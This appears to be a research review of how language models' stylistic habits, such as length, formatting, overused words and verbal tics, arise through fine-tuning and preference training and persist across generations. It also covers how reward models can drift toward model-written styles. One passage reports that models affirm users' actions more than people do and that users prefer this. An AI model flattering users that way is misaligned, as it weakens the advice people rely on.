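Researchers have tracked length from round to round more often than any other feature of style, and their results show that a starting style can change a great deal. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on 3,200 human-written demonstrations and on examples of how to grade answers. The model then wrote four answers to each new prompt and graded them from 0 to 5. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt became a training pair for DPO.

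The first model beat GPT-4 Turbo in 9.94% of comparisons on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of 805 prompts with GPT-4 as the judge. The win rate rose to 15.38% after one round of DPO and 20.44% after two. Yuan and colleagues note as a limitation that the answers also became longer, so some of the gain may come from GPT-4 rating long answers more highly.

The grading instructions probably encouraged a particular style, because an answer could earn the fourth of five points only if it was well organized, addressed the question comprehensively, and was clearly written from an AI assistant's perspective. A short, casual reply could therefore be correct and still lose to a longer one.

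*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports results for a 7-billion-parameter model trained on labels from a reward model. After three rounds without a length penalty, the model's answers averaged nearly three times the length of GPT-4's and contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complicated reasoning. Its raw win rate had risen quickly, but its length-controlled win rate, which estimates how often it would win if answer lengths were equal, was only 12%. A length penalty largely prevented the growth in length and still let the model improve.

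In both experiments, the grader and the training method affected the length of the final model's answers more than the length of the first model's answers did. Length is unusually easy to change, because almost any two answers differ in it. Since models supplied the labels, these results don't show that people wanted longer answers.

### Variety lost between training stages

Researchers have also compared models at successive stages of a single pipeline, such as before and after supervised fine-tuning. Stages differ from rounds because both the method and the data change from one stage to the next. These comparisons can show where a pipeline loses variety, but not whether repeating the same stage would reduce it further.

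Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, compared 13 versions of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3. Ai2 released this model in several lines, including Think, which reasons at length before answering, and Instruct, which answers directly. The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, from summarizing news to writing stories, and removed the reasoning before measuring variety. The table shows the average distance between embeddings, as a share of the pretrained model's:

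| After | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| DPO | 34% | 39% |
| Reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Think lost most of its variety during supervised fine-tuning, when it learned from demonstrations written by only two models. Ai2 started Instruct's supervised fine-tuning from that fine-tuned Think model. Along this path, variety fell from 100% to 38% in Think's supervised fine-tuning, recovered to 62% in Instruct's, and dropped to 39% at DPO. Karouzos and colleagues place Instruct's collapse at DPO, which caused the largest loss after the two lines split, but the earlier drop to 38% was larger.

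Broader demonstrations brought back a good part of the variety that narrow ones had removed, so a model's early narrowing doesn't fully determine its later variety. In Qin and colleagues' experiment, drawing more answers from a narrowed model was a poor substitute for older data. New material from outside the model seems to undo narrowing more effectively than further sampling from it, though the two studies differ in almost every other respect.

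The Olmo comparison can't separate the effect of the data from the effect of the order in which Ai2 used it, because Instruct began from a model whose answers had already become less varied. But the researchers did rule out the possibility that Think gave similar answers because it always reasoned in the same format first. When they made it answer without reasoning, variety didn't recover on most tasks, though accuracy fell by 8 to 32 points on six tasks with checkable answers.

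Some of the lost variety didn't matter to users, because a pretrained model that makes many different mistakes scores as more varied, and training that removes the mistakes lowers the score. Among correct answers alone, 38% of the drop remained on one set of programming problems and 83% on a test of following exact instructions. In story writing, Think and Instruct lost about 63% of the pretrained model's variety, but an automatic judge preferred their stories more than 97% of the time. Versions that skipped both supervised fine-tuning and DPO kept nearly all their variety in stories but won only about half of these comparisons.

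The older OLMo 2 also lost most of its variety at supervised fine-tuning. *I've Seen How This Goes* (Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng, 2026) drew ten answers per prompt from each stage of the 7-billion-parameter version. Another model read the answers one after another, and the paper measured how well the earlier answers helped it predict the last. If the answers are all alike, the last one is easy to predict, so little surprise remains. The paper multiplied the remaining surprise by a measure of how plausible each answer was by itself, so that gibberish would not count as variety.

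On 150 general prompts, the score fell from 0.481 for the pretrained model to 0.329 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.286 after DPO and 0.281 after reinforcement learning. Supervised fine-tuning accounted for about three-quarters of the total drop on these prompts, and a little under two-thirds on 39 prompts chosen to invite varied answers. The pretrained model received the prompts as plain text while the others received them in a chat format, which could explain part of the first drop.

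In both generations of Olmo, much of the narrowing happened before the model learned from any preferences. A developer who starts collecting comparisons at that point is choosing from a smaller range of answers.

### What the measures of variety miss

These studies use the word "diversity" for quantities that can move in opposite directions. In Karouzos and colleagues' story-writing test, Think's vocabulary score rose from 0.23 to 0.80 while the distance between its embeddings fell from 0.54 to 0.20. It was telling more similar stories in more varied words. Each measure has its own blind spot:

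| Measure | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct n-grams | Variety of wording | Answers with the same content in different words |
| Distance between embeddings | Variety of meaning | A shared layout or stock phrase in answers about different things |
| Vendi score | The effective number of different answers, calculated here from embeddings | The same features that the embeddings miss |
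| Contradiction score | Whether answers make conflicting claims | The difference between several viewpoints and one confused model |
| Surprise after reading the other answers | Any shared pattern that the reading model can detect | Patterns it can't detect |

The surprise measure can in principle detect habits such as opening every answer in the same way, so it could be useful for studying style. But its scores depend heavily on the model that reads the answers. In one of Khoriaty and colleagues' checks, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model gave scrambled answers a higher score than coherent ones (0.29 against 0.19). The measure was also less accurate than sentence embeddings at classifying answers that people had written to be either similar or different. On the task where it did best, it classified 85% correctly, compared with 90% for embeddings.

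None of these measures identifies the style a model uses, which is a larger problem for the question of starting style. A model could switch entirely from lists to prose and keep the same variety score. In Roe and colleagues' DPO experiments, a measure of how many plausible next words the model had at each step rose as the luck trait grew stronger, because the model was finding more ways to be superstitious. This measure fell only in runs where the model became incoherent.

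Their trait scores have the opposite weakness, since a score for bliss doesn't measure changes in anything else. As bliss grew under DPO, the sentences in the answers became very short ("Let it roll in. Let it pass."). The coherence score fell only slightly, but the change became obvious when the researchers counted characters per sentence. To follow a starting style through several rounds, a researcher would need to count specific features, such as length, lists, openings and stock phrases, and also measure overall variety.

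### The missing comparison of starting styles

The closest match to a long series of rounds with human raters is Meta's development of its chat characters for Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions that Meta developed from Llama 3.1 between January 2024 and September 2025. Trained annotators chose the more engaging of two replies, and a reward model fitted to their choices provided the main training signal. Meta also used data on users' behavior, such as whether they continued the conversation. Seven of the eight versions released after the public launch increased user engagement in week-long controlled tests.

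During this process, Meta filtered out pairs of replies that differed too much in length or number of emojis, among other constraints, so that the reward model wouldn't treat those features as signs of quality. If the remaining replies are about equally long, little can be learned from the annotators' choices about what length they like, and training does less to change whatever length the model already favors. In every round, annotators also had to say whether a reply was "templated", meaning that it repeated a phrase or pattern found in other replies. Nie and colleagues list this among the most frequent failures, so human comparisons alone evidently didn't eliminate the problem.

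All 15 versions descend from one model family, and Meta changed the data, questions and training along the way, so the project can't show whether a starting model with a different style would have led to the same result. The other experiments don't show this either, because Roe and colleagues varied the starting trait but had no raters, while Qin and colleagues used fixed answers to mathematical problems.

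No published study appears to have varied only the starting style and then followed the models through several rounds of training on human preferences. Such a study could train two copies of a pretrained model on demonstrations with the same content, written as lists for one and as prose for the other. Both models would then go through several rounds of the same preference training, with the same raters comparing answers from within each model. If the models' styles converged, the effect of the starting style would be fading. If the styles stayed different, raters could compare the two models' answers directly to show whether they preferred one style.

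## Why some stylistic habits persist across model generations

Anyone can also study how long a habit lasts by counting how often a phrase appears in the output of a released model and its successor. *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a verbal tic as an expression or pattern that keeps recurring with little reason in the conversation. A high count doesn't prove that a word is a tic, since a medical answer has to repeat medical terms. The researchers also found few comparable measurements of the newest models. Developers sometimes make measurement harder by changing a model without renaming it. In September 2026, for example, Xiaomi replaced MiMo-V2.6-Pro three days after its release with a version that repeats itself less, and kept the old name.

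### Goblins in ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) gives an unusually detailed account of one verbal tic. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, and OpenAI began checking it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked for those words to be included. OpenAI reports that ChatGPT's use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the launch, and its use of "gremlin" by 52%. The words mostly appeared in metaphors, and OpenAI didn't find the increase especially alarming at the time.

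The creatures became more common with GPT-5.4. OpenAI found that they clustered in conversations where users had selected a personality called "Nerdy", which added instructions to be playful and to enjoy the strangeness of the world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. Its responses averaged about 78 times as many goblin mentions as ChatGPT's other responses.

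The instructions only partly explained this. OpenAI also compared answers its models had written to the same tasks during reinforcement learning, some with creature words and some without. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, a reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality tended to give higher scores to the answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but mentions also rose without them, by nearly the same proportion from a lower starting level. OpenAI concludes that the habit transferred from Nerdy training to the model's other answers.

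OpenAI also describes how such a habit could pass to a later model. Rewards for playfulness make the tic more common in the model's answers, and developers then use some of those answers as demonstrations for supervised fine-tuning. When OpenAI searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, it found many examples that mentioned goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many that mentioned raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did.

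OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking fell. The company also removed the reward that favored creatures and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, so OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its coding tool. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which forbids mentioning these creatures or other animals "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

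The case is good evidence that a reward can make a minor habit common and that the habit can spread beyond the prompts where training rewarded it. The model must already have written some creature metaphors for the reward to reinforce. But in its account, OpenAI traces the growth to a reward for one personality and doesn't link the habit to raters' choices or to the style of a starting model.

The evidence for inheritance is also incomplete. OpenAI mentions preference data as another possible route, but it documents reuse only in supervised fine-tuning. GPT-5.5 began training before OpenAI found the cause, so it could have learned the habit from the demonstrations, the faulty reward, or both. OpenAI could separate these effects with an ablation, training one copy of the model with the creature examples and another without them, but it didn't publish one.

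### Four explanations for a lasting habit

A habit might last because raters like it, because they are indifferent and the model keeps what it started with, because developers reuse models' answers as training data, or because different developers use similar data and methods. These explanations predict different observations:

| Explanation | Observation that would support it |
|---|---|
| Raters like the habit | Raters choose the answer with the habit clearly more than half the time when the content is the same, and preference training makes the habit more common |
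| Raters are indifferent, and the model inherits the habit | Raters split about evenly, and models that start with different habits keep them through preference training |
| Developers reuse models' answers | Editing the habit out of the reused answers makes it less common in the next model |
| Developers share data and methods | The habit appears in unrelated models at about the same time and is rarer in models trained on other material |

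A habit can persist for more than one reason. In theory, styles that earn equal rewards keep their starting ratio, so a habit that raters don't care about can survive from one round of training to the next. But a new generation often starts from a newly pretrained model, which hasn't been through the previous generation's fine-tuning. The habit must then enter the new model some other way, and reused answers are an obvious candidate.

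### Overused words

Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, studied words such as "nuanced" and "underscore", which language models use more often than scientists do. They took 9,853 abstracts of medical papers from 2020 and had two versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue the first half of each. One was the pretrained model and the other was the finished model, which Meta had trained to follow instructions.

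Meta's later training, rather than pretraining, seems to have caused most of the model's overuse of certain words. The pretrained model used "nuanced" 0.6 times per million words, and the finished model used it 51.4 times. "Underscore" rose from 4.3 to 124.9. The finished model used 814 words significantly more often than the pretrained one did, and it used all but one of them more often than the human authors did in the real second halves of their texts.

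To test whether raters like these words, Juzek and Ward used the finished model to write many abstracts from the same keywords. They then selected 30 pairs of similar length, one with many of the overused words and one with few. They recruited 400 participants from countries such as Kenya, Nigeria and the Philippines, because technology companies often hire raters in the Global South. After they excluded careless participants, 4,039 ratings remained, and 52.4% of these were for the abstract with more overused words.

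The researchers conclude that people systematically prefer texts with these words, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. Their main test treats all the ratings as independent, although each participant gave up to 20 and everyone judged pairs from the same set of 30. They also ran a regression that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but the test they report from it compares the preference rate with zero instead of 50%. The regression's figures imply a 95% confidence interval of about 49% to 55%, so raters may have had no preference.

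A real preference of 52.4% for the wordier style could still have a large effect, since one ideal round of training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of that style by about 2.6.

The most conspicuous words don't fit this explanation well. Participants chose the abstract with more overused words 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", the word with the largest increase, and 54.5% of the time when it didn't. Juzek and Ward report that the 201 participants in India in their earlier study, *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?* (2024), also seemed to dislike texts with "delve". Raters may have liked these words before they became known as signs of AI writing. The researchers also chose to analyze "nuanced" only after seeing the data, so that result needs to be replicated.

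Models could also overuse certain words because they were trained on answers from earlier models. Juzek and Ward consider preference training the most plausible cause because they know of no evidence that the other differences between the two versions lead to overuse. But Meta's team trained Llama 3 on many demonstrations written by earlier models, and it could have learned the words those models overused. Researchers could test the two explanations by counting the words after supervised fine-tuning and again after preference training. Ai2 releases its Olmo models at both stages, so this wouldn't require training a new model.

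### Lists, openings and praise

*From Lists to Emojis* (2024) examined nearly 50,000 human choices from Chatbot Arena, among other datasets, and found that people favored longer answers, bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. When GPT-4 judged responses, it favored the same features, but it also favored emojis and links, which people did not. A developer who replaces human raters with GPT-4 could therefore train a model to use more emojis than people want.

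People on Chatbot Arena may choose answers with lists for their content rather than their format. The answers come from different models, and a model that uses more lists may also give better information. Showing raters the same answer as a list and as prose would be a cleaner test of whether they prefer lists.

Developers seem to introduce most of a model's layout habits after pretraining. In *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025) replaced every word in models' answers with a placeholder, keeping only formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. They then trained a classifier to identify which of four models had written each answer. It was right 77.7% of the time for models trained to follow instructions, but only 38.5% for the pretrained versions of the same models, which mostly write plain text. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. The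 two groups of models received different kinds of prompts, however, which may explain part of the gap.

Layouts also differed between developers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from Anthropic, wrote many answers without bold text or headings, while the other four chat models in the study used them more often. If raters' preference for formatting were the only cause, the models should have been more alike. Developers may have used different demonstrations or raters, or chosen different layouts.

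Stock openings also vary between models. The classifier could identify the source of about half the answers from the first token (a word or part of a word) alone. OpenAI's GPT-4o often began with "Certainly", while Claude often referred to the text the user had supplied ("According to the text"). A universal preference for one opening can't explain these differences. They could be inherited or come from the developers' own data. Comparing the same answer with and without "Certainly" would show whether raters care about it.

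The strongest evidence that people like a model's default habits concerns praise and agreement. In a study described by Wu and colleagues, 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often, on average, than people did. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, people preferred the more approving assistants and trusted them more, even though the approving advice made people less willing to repair conflicts. Preference training could therefore bring this habit back in every round, even if a developer removed it from the starting model.

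### How easily a model can be identified

If starting styles have lasting effects, models with different origins should remain distinguishable. Sun and colleagues tested this with GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3. They collected 11,000 answers from each model to the same prompts, trained a classifier on 10,000 from each and tested it on the rest. It identified the right model 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

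The models differ in more than layout. For the four instruction-trained models, classifier accuracy fell only from 96.3% to 91.4% when the researchers asked for plain text without lists or bold. For the five chat models, accuracy was still 88.9% after the researchers removed punctuation and shuffled the words of each answer, so much of the information that distinguishes the models is in their word choice. When GPT-4o mini translated the answers into Chinese, a classifier trained on the translations was right 91.8% of the time. When GPT-4o mini summarized each answer in one paragraph, accuracy fell to 58.1%, still far above chance, which suggests that the models also differ in the content of their answers.

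Distinct styles don't by themselves prove inheritance, because developers also use different raters and rewards. Two further experiments by Sun and colleagues come closer to isolating the effect of the starting material:

- They fine-tuned two pretrained models from different developers, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B, on the same dialogues, which ChatGPT had written. The classifier's accuracy in telling the two apart fell from 96.5% to 59.8%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.
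- They fine-tuned one pretrained model, Qwen2.5 7B, twice, once on answers from Llama and once on answers from Gemma. The classifier could tell the two resulting models apart 98.9% of the time.

The demonstrations therefore influenced the final style much more than the pretrained model did. This is strong evidence for the third explanation, that habits pass between models through reused answers. It also supports the idea that supervised fine-tuning largely creates the style a model has when preference training begins. But the models had no preference training afterward, so the experiments can't show how long an inherited style would last.

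### How different models can still answer alike

*Artificial Hivemind* seems to point the other way. The researchers gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 answers per request from each model. They used embeddings to measure how similar the answers were, with identical answers scoring 1. In their detailed results for 25 models, different models' answers to the same request had average similarities between 0.71 and 0.82. Asked to describe a line of phone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used phrases such as "sleek, without compromising". The researchers suggest that shared data or training on other models' answers could be the cause, but they didn't test this.

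Much of this similarity comes from answering the same request. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed answers from 43 of the original models. Answers to different requests had a median similarity of about 0.11, while answers to the same request had a median of 0.70 to 0.72 even when they expressed different ideas, such as comparing time to a river and to a thief. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs scored above 0.8, compared with 61% of a model's answers to the same request in the original study, which used a sampling method meant to increase variety. The models do repeat ideas, but less than the raw scores suggest.

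Counting repeated metaphors avoids the problems with embeddings. Schaeffer and colleagues asked each of 15 newer models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for 50 metaphors about time, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. In the original study, 90.2% of the answers from 43 open models did. But time was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tested, and the river is among the oldest human metaphors for time. Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect one in a small pilot but suspected that language models had written most of the submissions.

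Models can share an idea and still express it in recognizably different ways. The embeddings in these studies barely capture a model's own style. Answers from the same model to different requests had an average similarity of 0.111, compared with 0.109 for answers from different models. But a classifier can use any consistent difference, even one that barely affects the meaning.

One such difference is how often models use contractions such as "don't". Rudnicka and Juzek (2026), in *Beyond "AI Language"*, had several models write about health misinformation. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 used about 30,600 contractions per million words and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Mini about 1,240. In 300-word answers, that is about nine contractions per answer from Claude and one every three answers from GPT. A reader who counted contractions could usually tell which model wrote which answer, even if both made the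 same points.

The data behind *Artificial Hivemind* also show signs of both patterns. For each request, the researchers took the 50 most similar of 1,250 answers from 25 models, and these came from about eight models on average. If the models had nothing in common, all 50 would come from one model. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 models would be represented if it made no difference which model wrote an answer.

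Two models can be similar because they inherited the same habits from a common source, as Llama and Gemma did from ChatGPT's dialogues. Commercial models may also inherit habits from one another. Sun and colleagues trained a classifier on five models other than Grok, then had it assign each of Grok's answers to one of the five. It assigned 82.8% of them to ChatGPT. Grok's developer may have trained it on text from ChatGPT, or the two companies may have used similar methods. The classifier also had to choose one of the five even if none was a close match.

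Shared sources could also help explain why nearly all of the 21 models that Zhang and colleagues compared leaned toward the same values in English. But raters with similar tastes could produce the same result from very different starting models. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to know which demonstrations each developer used, and most commercial developers don't publish them.

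### Changes from one generation to the next

If inheritance were the main influence, a developer's new models should write much like its old ones. Rudnicka and Juzek checked this by comparing texts other researchers had collected from six models in 2024 with texts they themselves generated from six models in 2026, using the same prompts.

For the texts on health misinformation, the researchers measured how often each model used 150 common words. The pattern that accounted for the most variation between texts (37.6%) separated the 2024 set from the 2026 set almost completely. The 2024 texts were more formal and relied on abstract nouns, while the 2026 texts were more direct and argumentative, with words such as "because", "but" and "truth". Only Mistral Nemo fell on the wrong side. The researchers had placed it in the 2026 set, but its developer released it in mid-2024, so the exception fits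 the idea that a model's style depends on when it was made.

Some habits changed sharply within a single line of models, so any style the newer models inherited did not keep these habits constant. The 2024 version of Claude Haiku used about 2,550 contractions per million words, a twelfth of the rate in Haiku 4.5. Safety disclaimers at the start of an answer became more common in the Claude line, reaching 46% of texts in Haiku 4.5, but almost disappeared from OpenAI's line, falling to 0.2% in GPT-5.4 Mini.

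Rudnicka and Juzek conclude that a model's generation predicts its style better than its family does. This comparison is fairly limited because only three families appear in both sets, and the models also differ in size and typical answer length. The shift happened in models from several developers at once, which is consistent with developers sharing data and methods. The researchers suggest that major developers may buy training text from the same suppliers. The shift could also come from a change in what raters prefer, or from developers training on answers from each other's models.

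Olmo 3 could help separate these possibilities because it has the newer, more direct and argumentative style, and Ai2 has published its training data, including the many demonstrations that other developers' models wrote. Researchers could check whether those demonstrations already have this style, and whether Olmo 3 writes this way before preference training.

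## Whether the alignment target drifts toward what models already produce

A model's style can change because training has brought it closer to what raters want, or because the training target has changed. That target is usually called "human preferences", which can mean raters' actual preferences among all possible answers, their recorded choices from the candidate sets they saw, or the fitted reward (the reward model's scores).

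Raters' recorded choices and the reward fitted to them both depend on what models write, so they can change even when raters' actual preferences don't. The worry is that they will drift toward favoring the kinds of answers models already write, even where raters would prefer something else.

### A reward that changes sign

Suppose raters' actual preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, with a score of 2 for plain paragraphs, 1 for lists with headings and 0 for lists without headings. Raters then choose paragraphs over lists with headings 73% of the time, and lists with headings over lists without them equally often. To keep the example simple, assume the reward model can learn only how many points headings add or subtract.

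In the first round, half of the model's answers are paragraphs and half are lists with headings. Before the second round, the developer retrains the model on demonstrations that are all lists, and the new model uses headings in half of its answers. The developer fits a new reward model to each round's choices.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Raters' favorite among all three styles | Paragraphs | Paragraphs |
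| Styles in the candidate sets | Paragraphs, lists with headings | Lists with headings, lists without |
| Recorded choices when the styles differ | 73% for the answer without headings | 73% for the answer with headings |
| Fitted reward for headings | −1 | +1 |

The second reward model gives a paragraph the same score as a list without headings, because neither has any. It predicts that a paragraph would beat a list with headings 27% of the time, when the true figure is still 73%.

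A more flexible reward model could tell paragraphs from lists, but the second batch of choices contains no information about whether raters prefer one to the other. Pooling both batches, as Meta did for Llama 3's reward model, would keep that information, but only if some earlier model wrote paragraphs. The fitted reward can also change when every style is present, as in the earlier example where the share of rambling answers determined whether lists or plain prose ranked first.

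### Why win rates don't reveal drift

Developers often measure progress by asking raters to compare a new model with the previous one. If training on the second reward leads the model to use headings in every list, it will beat its predecessor 62% of the time. That improvement is real, but the new model would still win only 27% of comparisons with plain paragraphs, up from 19%. The developer won't discover this gap by comparing the two models, because neither writes paragraphs.

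Comparisons with older versions can reveal the problem if one of them wrote in the missing style. The second-round model would win only 29% of the time against the first-round model, which would alert the developer. But if the starting model never wrote paragraphs, every version could beat the one before it and still lose to paragraphs. Replacing the raters with the reward model would hide the problem completely, because the reward model scores lists with headings above paragraphs.

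A better test uses answers the model wouldn't normally produce, such as ones written by people or by a model told to use a style it usually avoids. Readers compare these with the model's usual answers without knowing the source, and the reward model scores the same pairs. If readers choose the outside answers much more often than the reward model predicts, the reward model fails to capture something they want. If readers also reject them, the reward model's low scores for those answers are justified.

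A single test of this kind can show a gap, but not whether it is growing. To measure drift, a developer could save a set of pairs and score them with the reward model from each round. The texts and the readers' original choices would stay the same, so any change in the scores would come from the reward model.

Readers can sometimes identify the source of a text without labels. In *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025), 19 annotators distinguished human from AI text with an average accuracy of 87.6% across 16 datasets in nine languages. They did not always prefer the human text, particularly when they couldn't clearly identify its source. Some readers may therefore be reacting to who they think wrote an answer. Researchers could test this by asking readers to guess the source after they choose, then checking whether the guesses explain the choices.

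Developers can also run a cheaper check using choices people have already made. *BiasReducer* (2026) selects pairs from a public Chatbot Arena dataset in which people preferred the shorter answer, even though the other was at least 1.3 times as long and had at least as much formatting. A reward model with a strong bias toward long, formatted answers would do badly on these pairs. But a reward model that always favored the shorter answer would get every pair right, so developers need to test ordinary pairs as well. Models wrote both answers, so this check also can't cover styles that models don't use.

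### How automatic scorers treat human writing

Some of the earliest evidence comes from research on detecting AI text. In *ReMoDetect*, Lee, Tack and Shin (2024) used an existing reward model to score text by people and by GPT-4. A randomly chosen GPT-4 story scored higher than a randomly chosen human story 92.8% of the time. The average across stories, news and biomedical text was 79%. Three other reward models showed the same tendency, and the gap was larger for essays and stories than for biomedical text written by experts.

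Lee and colleagues suggest that preference training has led models to write text that people would like more than human writing. They compare this to a Go program that outplays human experts. But the rules of Go determine who has won, whereas the only evidence of success here is the reward model's score. The team didn't ask any readers, so the reward model could instead be giving higher scores to a familiar style.

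*StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) did include people's judgments. It used a test of 1,133 prompts, each with four stories, to check whether a reward model gave its highest score to the story marked as best. For 509 of the prompts, a person wrote the best story and language models wrote the other three. For the rest, language models wrote all four.

Existing reward models did significantly worse when the best story was by a person. Over the whole test, four of the eight specialized reward models chose correctly less than 25% of the time. Guessing would be right about a quarter of the time, so these four must have been favoring some feature of the wrong stories. Another method, in which a language model grades each story, picked the best one 94% of the time when all four came from models, but only 54% of the time when the best was by a person.

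The way the team chose the best stories probably exaggerates this difference. In sets with a human story, they assumed that story was best and asked annotators only to confirm it. Of 600 cases, they dropped the 91 in which the annotators were unsure. For most of the sets written entirely by models, four AI judges ranked the stories and people checked the ranking. A scorer that shared the AI judges' preferences would therefore have an advantage on the model-written sets and a disadvantage on the others.

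Xia and colleagues also found that a reward model can learn to recognize human writing without learning what makes it good. When they trained one on pairs in which the human text was always the chosen answer, its accuracy on their test was below 30%. They suspect it relied on superficial differences between human and AI text. Their final reward model, trained on more carefully matched pairs, reached 75%. But the stories it selected had more extreme variation in sentence length than the stories marked as best, so it may have replaced one stylistic bias with another.

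*The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compares human evaluators with an AI judge more directly. Both rated stories on 11 aspects of creativity without any information about who wrote them. The human evaluators rated human and AI stories similarly, with significant differences only on authenticity and elaboration, both in favor of the AI stories. The AI judge's ratings of human and AI stories differed significantly on all 11 aspects, with a strong bias toward the AI stories. On some aspects, it gave every AI story the same score, regardless of which model wrote it.

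The problem also occurs outside fiction. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) tested reward models on the same material in White Mainstream English and in African American Language, a variety of English with its own grammar and vocabulary. The reward models predicted preferences less accurately for the African American Language texts. In one case, a reward model correctly favored a refusal to reveal a partner's phone PIN, but when the researchers translated the exchange into African American Language, it favored an answer that gave the PIN. The unfamiliar style affected a judgment that should have depended only on content.

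Other results are evidence against a general bias toward AI text. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) had a language model rewrite documents from MS MARCO, a collection of search queries and web pages that predates widespread AI writing. The AI judge showed no strong preference for the rewritten versions, but the experiment used only one combination of rewriter and judge. The judge also assessed how well each document answered a query, and style matters less for that than for the quality of a story.

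Reward models can also learn preferences about human writing when their training data includes it. *LitBench* (2025) trained reward models on 43,827 pairs of Reddit stories labeled with people's preferences and tested them on another 2,480. The models agreed with people 78% of the time, compared with 73% for the best general-purpose AI judge. A follow-up study with human readers found that they also agreed with people about new stories written by language models. Reward models therefore don't inevitably give human writing low scores.

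### What human readers prefer

Human readers don't consistently prefer human writing either. Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, asked graduates of leading US creative writing programs to write passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 acclaimed authors, and gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro the same instructions. For 30 of those authors, the team also fine-tuned ChatGPT on the author's complete works.

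The readers were 28 people with training in creative writing and 516 college-educated members of the public. They made 10,920 blind choices between a human passage and an AI passage. The paper mainly reports odds ratios, which correspond to these approximate rates of choosing the AI passage:

| Readers and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
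| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers, closeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| General readers, closeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |

When the AI was given only instructions, general readers chose its passages over those of trained writers somewhat more than half the time. This suggests that familiarity isn't the only reason reward models favor AI text. A reward model that scored the AI passages slightly higher would match general readers' choices but would get the trained writers' choices badly wrong.

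Trained writers also agreed with one another more than general readers did about the quality of the AI passages written from instructions. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, trained writers scored 0.41 and general readers scored 0.08. A developer who pools the choices of many general readers may learn a weak average preference that describes few of them well.

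The fine-tuned passages are evidence that a model's default style isn't the best it can do, even for readers who like it. With fine-tuning, general readers chose the AI passage for quality 70% of the time, up from 57%, and trained writers went from rejecting the AI passages to mildly preferring them. AI-detection software flagged 97% of the passages written from instructions and 3% of the fine-tuned ones. For trained writers, measurable features of style, such as cliché density, explained about 16% of the link between looking like AI text and losing the comparison.

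These rates come from separate comparisons with human passages, so the study doesn't show how often readers would choose the fine-tuned text over the default text. The task also gave fine-tuning an advantage, because the model had to imitate authors whose books it had just been trained on. The study didn't test any reward models.

Other research also finds a split between experts and the public. *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) describes studies in which lay readers often preferred AI texts, in one case over work by poets as famous as Shakespeare, and others in which expert judges consistently favored human writing. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), readers tended to prefer AI-revised scientific texts for clarity and excitement, but chose the human original in a substantial share of cases. They disagreed more about which version seemed trustworthy or authentic.

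There is good evidence that some automatic scorers favor AI fiction more than human readers do. The evidence is weaker for other kinds of writing. None of these studies scored the same texts with reward models from successive rounds, so they don't show that the gap grows as training continues.

### Whether developers need to look beyond the model's answers

A developer could reasonably accept some of this gap, because it has to release a model that exists, and raters' choices between answers that model can write directly help improve it. Learning that raters would prefer an essay by a great novelist doesn't help if no available model can write one as good.

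The reward model also doesn't have to be accurate everywhere. Halpern and colleagues point out that it matters only through the behavior of the model trained on it. If the language model never writes plain paragraphs, a wrong score for paragraphs doesn't affect any user. If it later starts writing them, raters will see them in the next round and can correct the score. In the earlier example with rambling answers, fresh candidates let raters correct an early mistake that favored lists. General readers' preference for AI passages also suggests that preference training hasn't taken models far from what many people like.

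The weakness of this defense is that earlier decisions determine which answers a model can easily write. In Chakrabarty and colleagues' study, trained writers didn't prefer the models' passages when the models had only instructions, but they did after fine-tuning, which cost a median of $81 per author. A developer who looked only at the original passages could have concluded that the models couldn't produce the better style. Similarly, Zhang and colleagues got a much wider range of values from a model just by asking for it.

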